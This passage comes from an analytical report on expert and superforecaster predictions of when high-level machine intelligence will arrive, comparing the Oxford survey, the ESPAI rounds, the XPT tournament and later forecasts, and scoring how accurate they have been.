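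If the proof is correct, it will be a remarkable result in one profession. HLMI, as Müller and Bostrom defined it, depends on how many professions a machine can do at an ordinary level, so a system could surpass every living mathematician and still not qualify. According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, called AI capabilities "spiky" in October. He said that models were already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics but could fall short in common sense.

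The evidence favours those who say that HLMI has not arrived. AI beats professionals on some tests, but nobody has shown a system that can take over the whole job in most professions. The claim that HLMI has arrived is no longer far-fetched, though, and people who count only cognitive work and accept some supervision could reasonably think that the threshold is close.

### What the survey's own curve implies

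The median respondent's three dates can be joined to give a rough probability for any year. Chances of 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040 are 40 percentage points apart over 18 years, so on a straight line the chance rises by about 2.2 points a year. By the end of 2026 it is

10% + 4 × (40% ÷ 18) ≈ 19%.

If HLMI does not exist by then, that 19% drops out and the remaining 81% covers all the later possibilities, including "never". The new median is the year by which half of that 81% falls, which is when the original curve reaches 19% + 40.5%, or about 59.5%. The curve rises from 50% in 2040 to 90% in 2075, or about 1.14 points a year, so it reaches 59.5% a little over eight years after 2040, making the updated median about 2048.

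The same calculation for each group gives these results:

| Group | Chance of HLMI by the end of 2026 | Original 50% date | Updated 50% date if there is no HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 15% | 2048 | 2054 |
| AGI | 19% | 2040 | 2046 |
| EETN | 18% | 2050 | 2060 |
| TOP100 | 13% | 2050 | 2053 |
| All | 19% | 2040 | 2048 |

These figures are rough because the straight lines are a simplification and each point on the curve is a median that may come from a different person. The TOP100 date moves least because that group gave HLMI the smallest chance of arriving by now.

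The scores also depend heavily on how HLMI is defined, which is disputed. A 19% forecast for 2026 scores 0.66 if Huang is right and judges decide that HLMI arrived that year, and 0.04 if they decide that it did not.

More importantly, the dates were updated only for the fact that HLMI hasn't arrived, not for anything else that has happened since 2012. That fact alone is a reason to expect a longer wait than at first, but evidence that HLMI is close could outweigh it.

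Even modest evidence from progress since 2012 would cancel the delay. After the update, the chance of HLMI by 2040 is (50 − 19) ÷ 81, or about 38%, and the chance that it comes later or never is 62%. The odds for 2040 return to even if the progress so far is 1.6 times as likely in a world where HLMI arrives by 2040 as in one where it doesn't. If it is three times as likely, the chance of HLMI by 2040 rises to about 65%.

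AI went from recognising objects in photographs to completing week-long software tasks in 14 years. That progress seems at least 1.6 times as likely if HLMI is less than 14 years away as if it is further off. A sceptic can reply that it would be common in either case, because systems can improve rapidly at checkable tasks and then stall for lack of judgement or continual learning. The real-world figures that Naam collected support this reply to some extent. But the sceptic would have to think that the progress is almost no evidence of how far away HLMI is, which is hard to maintain when the same models have also improved at law, finance and design.

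### Two readings of HLMI

If "most human professions" includes physical work in proportion to the number of people who do it, HLMI clearly does not exist yet, and it is too early to say whether the survey's dates were right. The 10% date passed without HLMI, as the respondents expected, and 2040 is still 14 years away. Better software may help to control robots, but progress in writing code and proving theorems is much weaker evidence about when machines will be able to care for patients or repair roofs. On this strict reading, the median of 2040 remains plausible, and so do dates well after it.

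If only cognitive work counts, HLMI requires a machine to match typical workers in most of the professions that people can do at a computer. Current systems still fall short on long projects, judgement and learning on the job, but they have come much closer than most respondents can have expected by 2026. If they keep improving at anything like the recent rate, HLMI in this sense will probably arrive before 2040, earlier than the survey's median date.

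If Hassabis's forecast comes true, the survey will not have missed badly. Its curve for the median respondent puts the chance of HLMI at 23% by 2028 and 28% by 2030. The TOP100 group would do slightly worse, with about 16% by 2028 and 19% by 2030.

Nobody can score the superintelligence forecasts on either reading until HLMI exists, because their two-year and 30-year periods start when HLMI arrives. If it had arrived with Astra in September 2026, the two-year forecast would resolve in September 2028 and the 30-year forecast in 2056. If it arrives in 2040, they will resolve in 2042 and 2070.

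Musk's claim does not change this. A machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions would at least match a typical human in them, so it would also be HLMI. According to Playtech, only 5.9% of the researchers who answered the Cybernews question on superintelligence thought it already existed. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* described it in September as not yet achieved. The two-year forecast may be hard to score even after HLMI arrives, because fair-minded judges who differ by two years about when a machine first met the definition could also disagree about whether superintelligence came in time.

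## How did later surveys of AI researchers change the dates?

Müller and Bostrom asked for dates only once, so their results can't show how expectations changed as AI improved. The best record of that is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 with almost identical questions. In the first round, researchers' date for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 20 years later than the Oxford median of 2040. By the fourth, at the end of 2024, it was 2042.

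However, HLMI is harder to achieve under ESPAI's definition. The Oxford questionnaire required a machine to match a typical human in most professions, whereas ESPAI requires unaided machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents disregard tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also estimate when such machines could be built, not when anyone would use them.

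### Four rounds of the same survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round. The team invited researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. Three of the team's five members had posts at FHI, so the project was not entirely separate from the Oxford surveys, but it drew on a much broader group than attendees of AGI conferences.

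*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the next two rounds. The 2022 round used the same two conferences, and the 2023 round added four more publication venues. AI Impacts asked the questions again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The date and response rate for that round in the table below come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

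| ESPAI round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

Portfolio gives 2059, not 2060, for the 2022 round. In the last round, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and AI Impacts then removed those it had invited by mistake.

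These response rates are lower than the Oxford survey's 31%, but AI Impacts did more to keep people with the strongest views from dominating the replies. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received about $50 each. In 2016, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of nonrespondents and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 had taken a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

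The 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, or by 2025. It did not arrive, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.01, the same as the Oxford median's 10% forecast for 2022. The next 10% forecast to come due is from the 2023 round, for 2027.

### Walsh repeats the Oxford question

The stricter definition could explain why the first ESPAI date was so much later than the Oxford one. We can check this against Walsh's survey from early 2017, which used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. Like them, Walsh asked when the probability of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

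His respondents included 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 101 robotics researchers. The AI authors' median date for a 50% chance was 2061, and the roboticists' was 2065. Although the definition was the same, the AI authors' date was 21 years later than the Oxford median and 11 years later than the TOP100 authors' date.

Walsh also surveyed readers of a news article about a poker program that had beaten some of the world's best players. Their median date was 2039. He points out that the Oxford respondents' dates were closer to these readers' than to the experts'. That supports his suspicion that the Oxford sample leaned towards early dates, but the readers had just read about an AI victory and had chosen to click on a link to the survey.

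Walsh's survey differed from the Oxford survey in two other ways. Respondents chose from a list of years (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075 and 2100, with "after 2100" and "never"), and Walsh estimated the medians by interpolating between them. His 90% dates, 2109 for the AI authors and 2118 for the roboticists, are particularly uncertain because "after 2100" has no upper limit. Before answering the HLMI question, respondents also had to judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation. Thinking about so many jobs may have reminded them how varied human work is and led them to choose later dates.

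Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a third definition in a survey of AI and machine learning researchers in late 2019. They asked when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now, and respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2060. People first contacted in 2019 had similar views to those who answered in 2016, so repeat respondents alone do not explain the result.

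These three definitions differ a great deal. Machines that could do most professions might still fail at many tasks, and machines that could do every task might cost more than people. Yet the dates from Walsh's AI authors, Zhang and colleagues' respondents and the first two ESPAI rounds all fall in 2060 or 2061. Either differences between the surveys happened to cancel out, or respondents paid little attention to the exact standard and gave a date for something like "human-level AI". In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues themselves call Walsh's question "almost identical" to theirs, although they explain in the appendix that the definition he used is less demanding.

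If the standard makes so little difference, it is unlikely to explain most of the 20-year gap between the Oxford median and the medians of later surveys. Selection is a better explanation, because the AGI group supplied so many of the Oxford answers. A lack of eminence is a less likely cause, because neither citation counts nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI in the 2016 ESPAI data.

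Where respondents had been undergraduates mattered much more. Those who had studied in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Many of the TOP100 authors came from the US, and their date of 2050 was earlier than the date of about 2090 that the North American group gave in 2016.

### The fall after 2022

From 2016 to 2022 the expected date hardly moved, so the remaining wait shortened by roughly one year each year, as happens when progress is about as fast as people expected. The date then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year.

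OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and many respondents had probably seen AI do things they had not expected so soon. Changes to the survey are a much less likely explanation. The questions were the same, and respondents from the four added venues had similar opinions to those from the original two. Grace and colleagues also found that the change among people who answered the same form of the question was very unlikely to be due to chance. The dates for four occupations moved earlier too.

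By December 2024 the date was another five years earlier, 18 years away compared with 45 in 2016. The field as a whole may have expected HLMI even sooner than the respondents did. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave earlier dates. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, since those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. If these researchers share their employers' expectations, including more of them would make the date earlier.

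The figure of 2042 is also nearly two years old. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, according to Playtech. So about two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would within five years. The poll suggests that expectations have continued to move earlier, but it doesn't show by how much, because respondents picked a period instead of giving probabilities and AGI in this poll was an easier standard than ESPAI's HLMI.

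### Why agreement is not accuracy

The four dates of 2060 or 2061 looked like a consensus. Grace and colleagues argued in 2017 that Walsh's similar result made their conclusions about expert views more robust. That was reasonable as a claim about what experts believed, but it did not make the date correct, and researchers in the same field abandoned that date soon after the 2022 round. If 2047 is closer to the truth, all four earlier surveys gave dates that were too late, whereas if 2060 is closer, the largest ESPAI round was less accurate than they were.

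Surveys of similar people can share the same errors. Researchers read the same papers and see the same demonstrations, and people who expect AI to advance far may be more likely to choose it as a career. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists this possible bias toward optimists among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Earlier results may also have influenced respondents, because ESPAI's invitations include links to past rounds. A return to the Oxford median is therefore weak evidence that the median was right.

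The 2023 survey had a larger sample than the 2022 one, so its average has a narrower margin of error, but the respondents still disagreed widely. AI Impacts acknowledges that the answers vary so much that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, although the group as a whole could still be right.

Grace and colleagues see some reason to trust AI researchers' forecasts, because progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular over long periods and experts may be able to extrapolate from it. But they also cite a long-term study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation.

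### Tasks and occupations

The biggest problem with quoting a single ESPAI date is that AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), which is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 the 50% date for FAOL was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for HLMI.

| ESPAI round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
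|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This is hard to make sense of because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. HLMI should therefore arrive at about the same time as FAOL or later, not decades earlier.

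AI Impacts asked each respondent either the HLMI question or the FAOL question, so no individual had to hold both views. Because it assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have had similar opinions on average. The gap must therefore come mostly from what they read on the form, which makes it a framing effect if the two questions describe the same event.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before people answered the FAOL question, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate is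 likely to give a late date for all jobs.

The answers about AI researchers suggest that the word "all" is only part of the explanation. In 2016, the median forecast for when machines could do an AI researcher's job ranged from 80 years among respondents who had studied in Europe to about 124 years among those who had studied in North America. The overall forecast for HLMI, which would include every task in AI research, was only 45 years. So respondents gave a much later date when asked about a particular job, even though the general question already covered it.

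AI Impacts has a third way to estimate when machines will reach human level, which is to ask researchers how much of the distance to human performance their own area has covered since they began working in it. If progress continues at the same average rate, the median area in 2023 would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for FAOL. But this calculation assumes that the remaining progress is no harder than the progress so far, and reaching human level in one research area is not the same as being able to do every job.

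The gap matters for the Oxford survey because Müller and Bostrom asked about "professions", which is closer to the wording for FAOL, but required only "most" of them. Dates for different occupations can be decades apart. The 2016 respondents expected machines to outperform truck drivers by 2027, retail workers by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. These occupations can't represent the whole economy, but they show how machines could master most jobs long before the last one. A date for FAOL is therefore too late for the Oxford definition, even if the respondents to both surveys had the same opinions.

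### Naming a year or a probability

AI Impacts also asks about every date in two forms. In the fixed-probabilities form, respondents name the years by which an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. In the fixed-years form, they give the probability that it will happen within periods such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Both give points on the same curve of probability over time, so a consistent person's answers to the two forms should agree.

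The fixed-years form produces later dates. In 2023 the wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years in that form and 17 years in the fixed-probabilities form. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the unprocessed answers. The median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years, but among those asked for the probability 20 years ahead, the median answer was only 30%.

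Nobody knows which form is more accurate. Grace and colleagues (2017) found no clear guidance in forecasting research, so they averaged the two, and AI Impacts has continued to do so.

Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities form, which probably made their date earlier than ESPAI's method would have. In 2023, combining the two forms lengthened the wait from 17 years to 24, a factor of about 1.4. If the effect was similar in 2013, it would have lengthened the Oxford wait from 27 years to about 38 and moved the date to about 2051. That would account for roughly half of the difference from the first ESPAI round. It can't explain why Walsh's experts gave 2061, because he also used the fixed-probabilities form.

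### Turning answers into one date

ESPAI's published dates require more calculation than the Oxford median. Each respondent provides three points, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fit a smooth curve to those points, which gives that person's probability for every year. They then average everyone's probabilities for each year and find the year when the average reaches 50%.

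Suppose three people give HLMI these chances of existing by each date:

| By | Person A | Person B | Person C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 90% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 2060 | 100% | 60% | 10% | 57% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 95% | 20% | 72% | 95% |

The mean is higher than the median in 2040 because one person is very confident that HLMI will come soon. It is lower in 2100 because another person still doubts that HLMI will have arrived. Adamczewski found the same pattern in all the ESPAI questions he examined. Averaging probabilities gives more weight to very early and very late arrival than taking the median does, so the median forecast is more confident.

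With AI Impacts' method, the combined forecast for FAOL doesn't reach an 80% chance until 2843, because many people gave it almost no chance even centuries from now. Averaging the years themselves would be worse, since the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

Adamczewski also criticised the gamma distributions that AI Impacts fits to each person's answers. These curves can match any two of a person's three points but not always the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three points, but this hardly changed the overall results.

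His most important change was to combine the answers about HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, using medians. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that publishing two results lets readers choose the one they prefer, and he found that the earlier HLMI date had received far more attention. But if the two wordings lead respondents to think about the question differently, combining their answers produces a compromise that may not match what any of them believes. He is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement, and has very low confidence that medians are better than means.

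He is much more confident about showing how far people disagree. In his combined forecast for 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance and a quarter gave more than 60%, a spread that readers can't see from a single date, whether 2047 or 2073.

### Comparing like with like

The 2023 respondents' raw answers can be compared with the Oxford ones without using ESPAI's curves or mixing its question forms. The table uses only medians from people who were given fixed probabilities and named a year for each.

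| Survey | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2012–2013 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Walsh's AI authors, 2017 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| ESPAI, 2023 (HLMI) | 2028 | 2043 | 2073 |
| ESPAI, 2023 (FAOL) | 2063 | 2093 | 2123 |

The 50% and 90% dates for HLMI in the 2023 survey are within three years of the Oxford ones. If the 2023 respondents took the stricter definition seriously, they were more optimistic about AI than the Oxford respondents. Someone who sees a 50% chance that machines will do every task by 2043 should see a higher chance that they will do most professions by then. But the earlier surveys suggest that many people don't adjust their answers much for the definition, so it would be unwise to convert the difference into a number of years.

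The change in opinion since 2022 is the most reliable result, because it appears in answers to the same questions and in the dates for both HLMI and FAOL. The earlier difference between Oxford respondents and mainstream researchers is probably real too, since it appears when Walsh uses the Oxford definition. Its size is uncertain, because his list of 70 occupations may have led his respondents to give later dates, as ESPAI's job questions seem to do for FAOL.

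Mainstream researchers now agree with the Oxford median if the comparison uses high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but their estimates are still decades later if it uses full automation of labor (FAOL). The Oxford survey's wording, "most professions", falls somewhere between the two, so the safest conclusion is that 2040 looked early to most AI researchers in 2017 and no longer does.

### Superintelligence after HLMI

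The ESPAI researchers also asked a version of the Oxford question about what would follow HLMI. The Oxford respondents gave a median 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI. ESPAI respondents gave a median chance of 50% in 2016, and 60% in 2022 and 2023, that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions within the same period. The median chance within two years was 10% in the Oxford survey and in all three ESPAI rounds.

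ESPAI's respondents gave lower probabilities over 30 years than Oxford's, even though their question started from more capable machines. ESPAI's machines could already do every task better than people, so they had less far to go than Oxford's, which only matched typical workers in most professions. The lower figures are further evidence that the AGI group, with its median of 90%, raised the Oxford result. The TOP100 median was 50%, the same figure mainstream researchers gave three years later. Opinion has since moved only part of the way towards the Oxford figure of 75%.

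The 2022 and 2023 respondents also assessed an argument for a rapid transition. If AI does nearly all research and development, it could speed up its own improvement and make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. That is hard to reconcile with only a 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI two years after HLMI, unless the respondent expects the acceleration to take most of the five years or to have less effect on AI's own abilities.

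### How the shorter forecasts have fared

Unlike the Oxford survey, ESPAI asked about a long list of specific tasks, with forecast dates that arrive much sooner. In 2016, respondents gave 20 of 32 milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years. Grace and colleagues wrote at the time that these milestones would provide evidence about how reliable individual experts were. The ten years ended in the middle of 2026, but there does not seem to be a published count of how many of the 32 milestones were reached on time.

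A few of the dates can already be compared with what has happened. Respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, so this forecast was probably too late. They expected machines to translate languages by 2024, which looks about right or slightly late for widely spoken languages. The summary of the 2016 results describes this as outperforming humans, but the list of tasks in the later paper sets the standard as a fluent amateur, not a professional translator. The 2027 forecast for truck driving is still open.

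The 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a complete payment-processing website by 2028. This probably became feasible early, since the best models can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week. In these later forecasts, "feasible" means that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. The forecasts are hard to score because a laboratory may be able to do something it has never tried, so judges have to guess whether an undemonstrated task is feasible.

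Changes in the dates between rounds don't reliably show how accurate the earlier forecasts were. Of the 18 tasks from 2016 that Grace and colleagues could compare, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates for 15 and earlier dates for three. The survey's design could produce later dates even if progress had not been slower than expected. AI Impacts kept tasks on the list even if machines might already have done them, and respondents could only give dates in the future. If the 2016 forecast for a task was 2020 and machines achieved it in 2019, someone answering in 2022 could not say 2019, and even an answer of "now" would count as two years later than the original forecast.

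Zhang and colleagues found that several near-term milestones had moved earlier by late 2019. Between 2022 and 2023, when most of the old tasks had the same problem in both rounds, dates moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. The average change was one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI. Part of the reason is that a task expected in five years can't move 13 years earlier, but respondents also seem to have changed their minds more about HLMI than about the steps towards it.

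A full count of the milestones would test the experts better than any single date for HLMI, because about half the milestones should happen by their 50% dates if the group is well calibrated. The 32 milestones would not be independent tests, though, because one unexpected advance could make many forecasts look too late. Large language models, for example, made essays, translation and simple programming possible within a few years of one another.

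## What did superforecasters expect, and how have they fared?

AI researchers know their subject, but few have shown that they can forecast it. Superforecasters have a proven record, though mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within two years. If their skill carries over to AI, their forecasts would be a better standard for judging the Oxford answers than another survey of researchers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a group of them forecast when advanced AI would arrive. Enough of the tournament's short-run questions have now resolved to give some idea of how well they understood the subject.

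### How the tournament worked

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which FHI published in March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Karger and Tetlock then helped run the XPT from June to October.

The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some in AI and others in nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts individually. The organisers then grouped them online with others of the same type, and later had superforecasters and experts try to persuade each other. Participants wrote down their reasons, and the organisers offered prizes for good ones and for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates, the organisers used reciprocal scoring.

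Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, whereas the Oxford questionnaire of 2012–2013 fitted on one web page. The extra effort did not remove selection bias. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers quoted these figures in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and one also gave dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. A participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, then waiting so long for feedback that their memory of the reasoning had faded.

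### The forecasts for AI

One question was whether Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. The median answers are from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*. The Oxford figures in the table again come from straight lines drawn between the 2012–2013 survey's median dates.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford respondents: HLMI exists | 28% | 61% | at least 90% |
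| XPT superforecasters: Bostrom affirms AGI | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| XPT experts of all kinds: Bostrom affirms AGI | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| XPT experts on AI: Bostrom affirms AGI | 9% | 46% | 87% |

If we draw a straight line between the superforecasters' last two figures, their forecast reaches 50% around 2077, 37 years after the Oxford median. However, only about 30 superforecasters and five AI experts answered this question. The Oxford survey's TOP100 group had roughly as many people as the superforecaster group.

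The wording could explain part of the difference. HLMI depends on what machines can do in most professions, whereas this question depends on what Bostrom says about AGI, and he might set a higher standard or wait for more proof. He was born in 1973, so people who gave high probabilities for 2100 were presumably judging whether AGI would exist, not whether he would be alive to say so. The Oxford respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while several XPT teams gave wars, deliberate slowdowns and unrelated catastrophes as reasons to expect AGI later.

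But the superforecasters also gave a late date for something easier than HLMI. The tournament asked when a single "advanced AI" system would meet four criteria:

- It can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it.
- It answers questions well across many fields of expertise.
- It is good at programming problems of the kind used in job interviews.
- It learns the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of no more than 100 hours of play.

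A machine could meet all four and still be unable to do most jobs. Even so, the superforecasters' median date was 2060, twenty years after the Oxford median for HLMI. The nine AI experts who answered gave a median of 2046.

The teams that expected a long wait argued that further progress might need new breakthroughs, that training data could run out and that the last part of the work might be the hardest. They also pointed to the poor record of earlier predictions about AI. Other teams replied that recent progress was impressive and might continue as developers built larger models. Discussion narrowed the spread of superforecasters' answers on the date of advanced AI, reducing the standard deviation by 38%, but the standard deviation of AI experts' answers rose by 35%.

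The answers also depended heavily on the question. In a survey after the tournament, which had no team discussion or rewards for accuracy, 78 superforecasters gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. A straight line through the answers to the question about Bostrom gives 42% for 2070. The stricter definition explains some of the difference, and more people answered the later survey. But only about 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, while about 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years.

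Other people with good forecasting records expected AI much sooner. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. It defined AGI as passing a demanding version of the Turing test, which was probably an easier target than the one in the Bostrom question. Its members had also seen ChatGPT, while the XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts thirty days before its release. Even so, 31% and 1% are too far apart to represent a single view among skilled forecasters.

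### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 questions had known outcomes, including four about achievements in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each group's probabilities with what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
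| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' Olympiad forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast was also poor, at 0.84.

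Domain experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of all four occurring would be about 65 times as high under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on rapid improvement in language models, so someone who failed to foresee that would probably get all of them wrong. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore much weaker than 65 to 1, and may be little stronger than a single question would provide.

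The machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt found a similar pattern in contests he ran between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. It is less clear which group did worse, because accounts differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind missed by the widest margins and kept underestimating progress in the second year, when machine learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the experts' errors as larger.

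### Why the two groups still tied

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

This is compatible with the AI results because the "domain experts" were AI experts on AI questions and climate experts on climate questions. On climate technology, the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, compared with 0.32 million from superforecasters. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also less accurate on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. A tendency to expect rapid change made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

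The four AI outcomes also have little effect on an average over 38 questions. If we score each as a yes-or-no question, superforecasters average 0.82 and experts 0.58 (lower is better). Averaged over all 38 questions, this gives the experts a lead of only about 0.025, which would disappear if they did just 0.028 worse than superforecasters, on average, on the other 34. Equal accuracy overall is therefore no reason to think the two groups are equally good at forecasting AI.

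Individual participants also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen, and partly to questions about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on AI tests where scores rose sharply, so its good result must have come from other questions. The finding also does not justify extending the steepest AI trend to 2040, since a rule that works over two or three years can fail over fifteen.

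The participants were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, and taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. But even the medians were no more accurate than trend extrapolation.

### When the forecasts were mostly right

The AI Digest, an online publication about AI, ran a survey for 2025 that shows people do not always underestimate AI. Its 421 respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030 under ESPAI's strict definition. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

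| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

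Of the five test forecasts, two were almost exact, two were fairly close, and the one for Cybench was far off. The respondents' stated uncertainty was also reasonable. For each test, between 70% and 87% of their 80% confidence ranges contained the result.

The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, though. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for its new o3 model that raised the top score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. These errors offset each other when Epoch combined the answers. The survey's forecasts also covered only one year, so they do not contradict the XPT results, which depended on foreseeing several years of progress.

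The respondents were much less accurate about revenue, which was nearly double their forecast. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the result. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but many respondents also underestimated growth, even though they already expected rapid progress. Epoch estimates that annualized revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while they had assumed it would double or triple. Revenue is an imperfect measure of how useful AI is, but it is closer to the Oxford question about professions than a mathematics test is.

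None of this shows that their date for HLMI was right. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the AI test results slightly better than those who expected it by then, but the difference was not significant. As Epoch points out, people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about how closely those scores relate to HLMI.

### Where the dates stand in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held in April and May. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave a date, assuming this would happen. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median date was 2050 for experts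 and 2047 for superforecasters.

Because of that assumption, these dates are earlier than the panel's overall forecast. The experts' figures imply a chance of AGI of roughly 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%) and roughly 50% only by the late 2050s. The question also asks when panelists will agree, which may be some time after AGI arrives. Such questions are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error of this kind.

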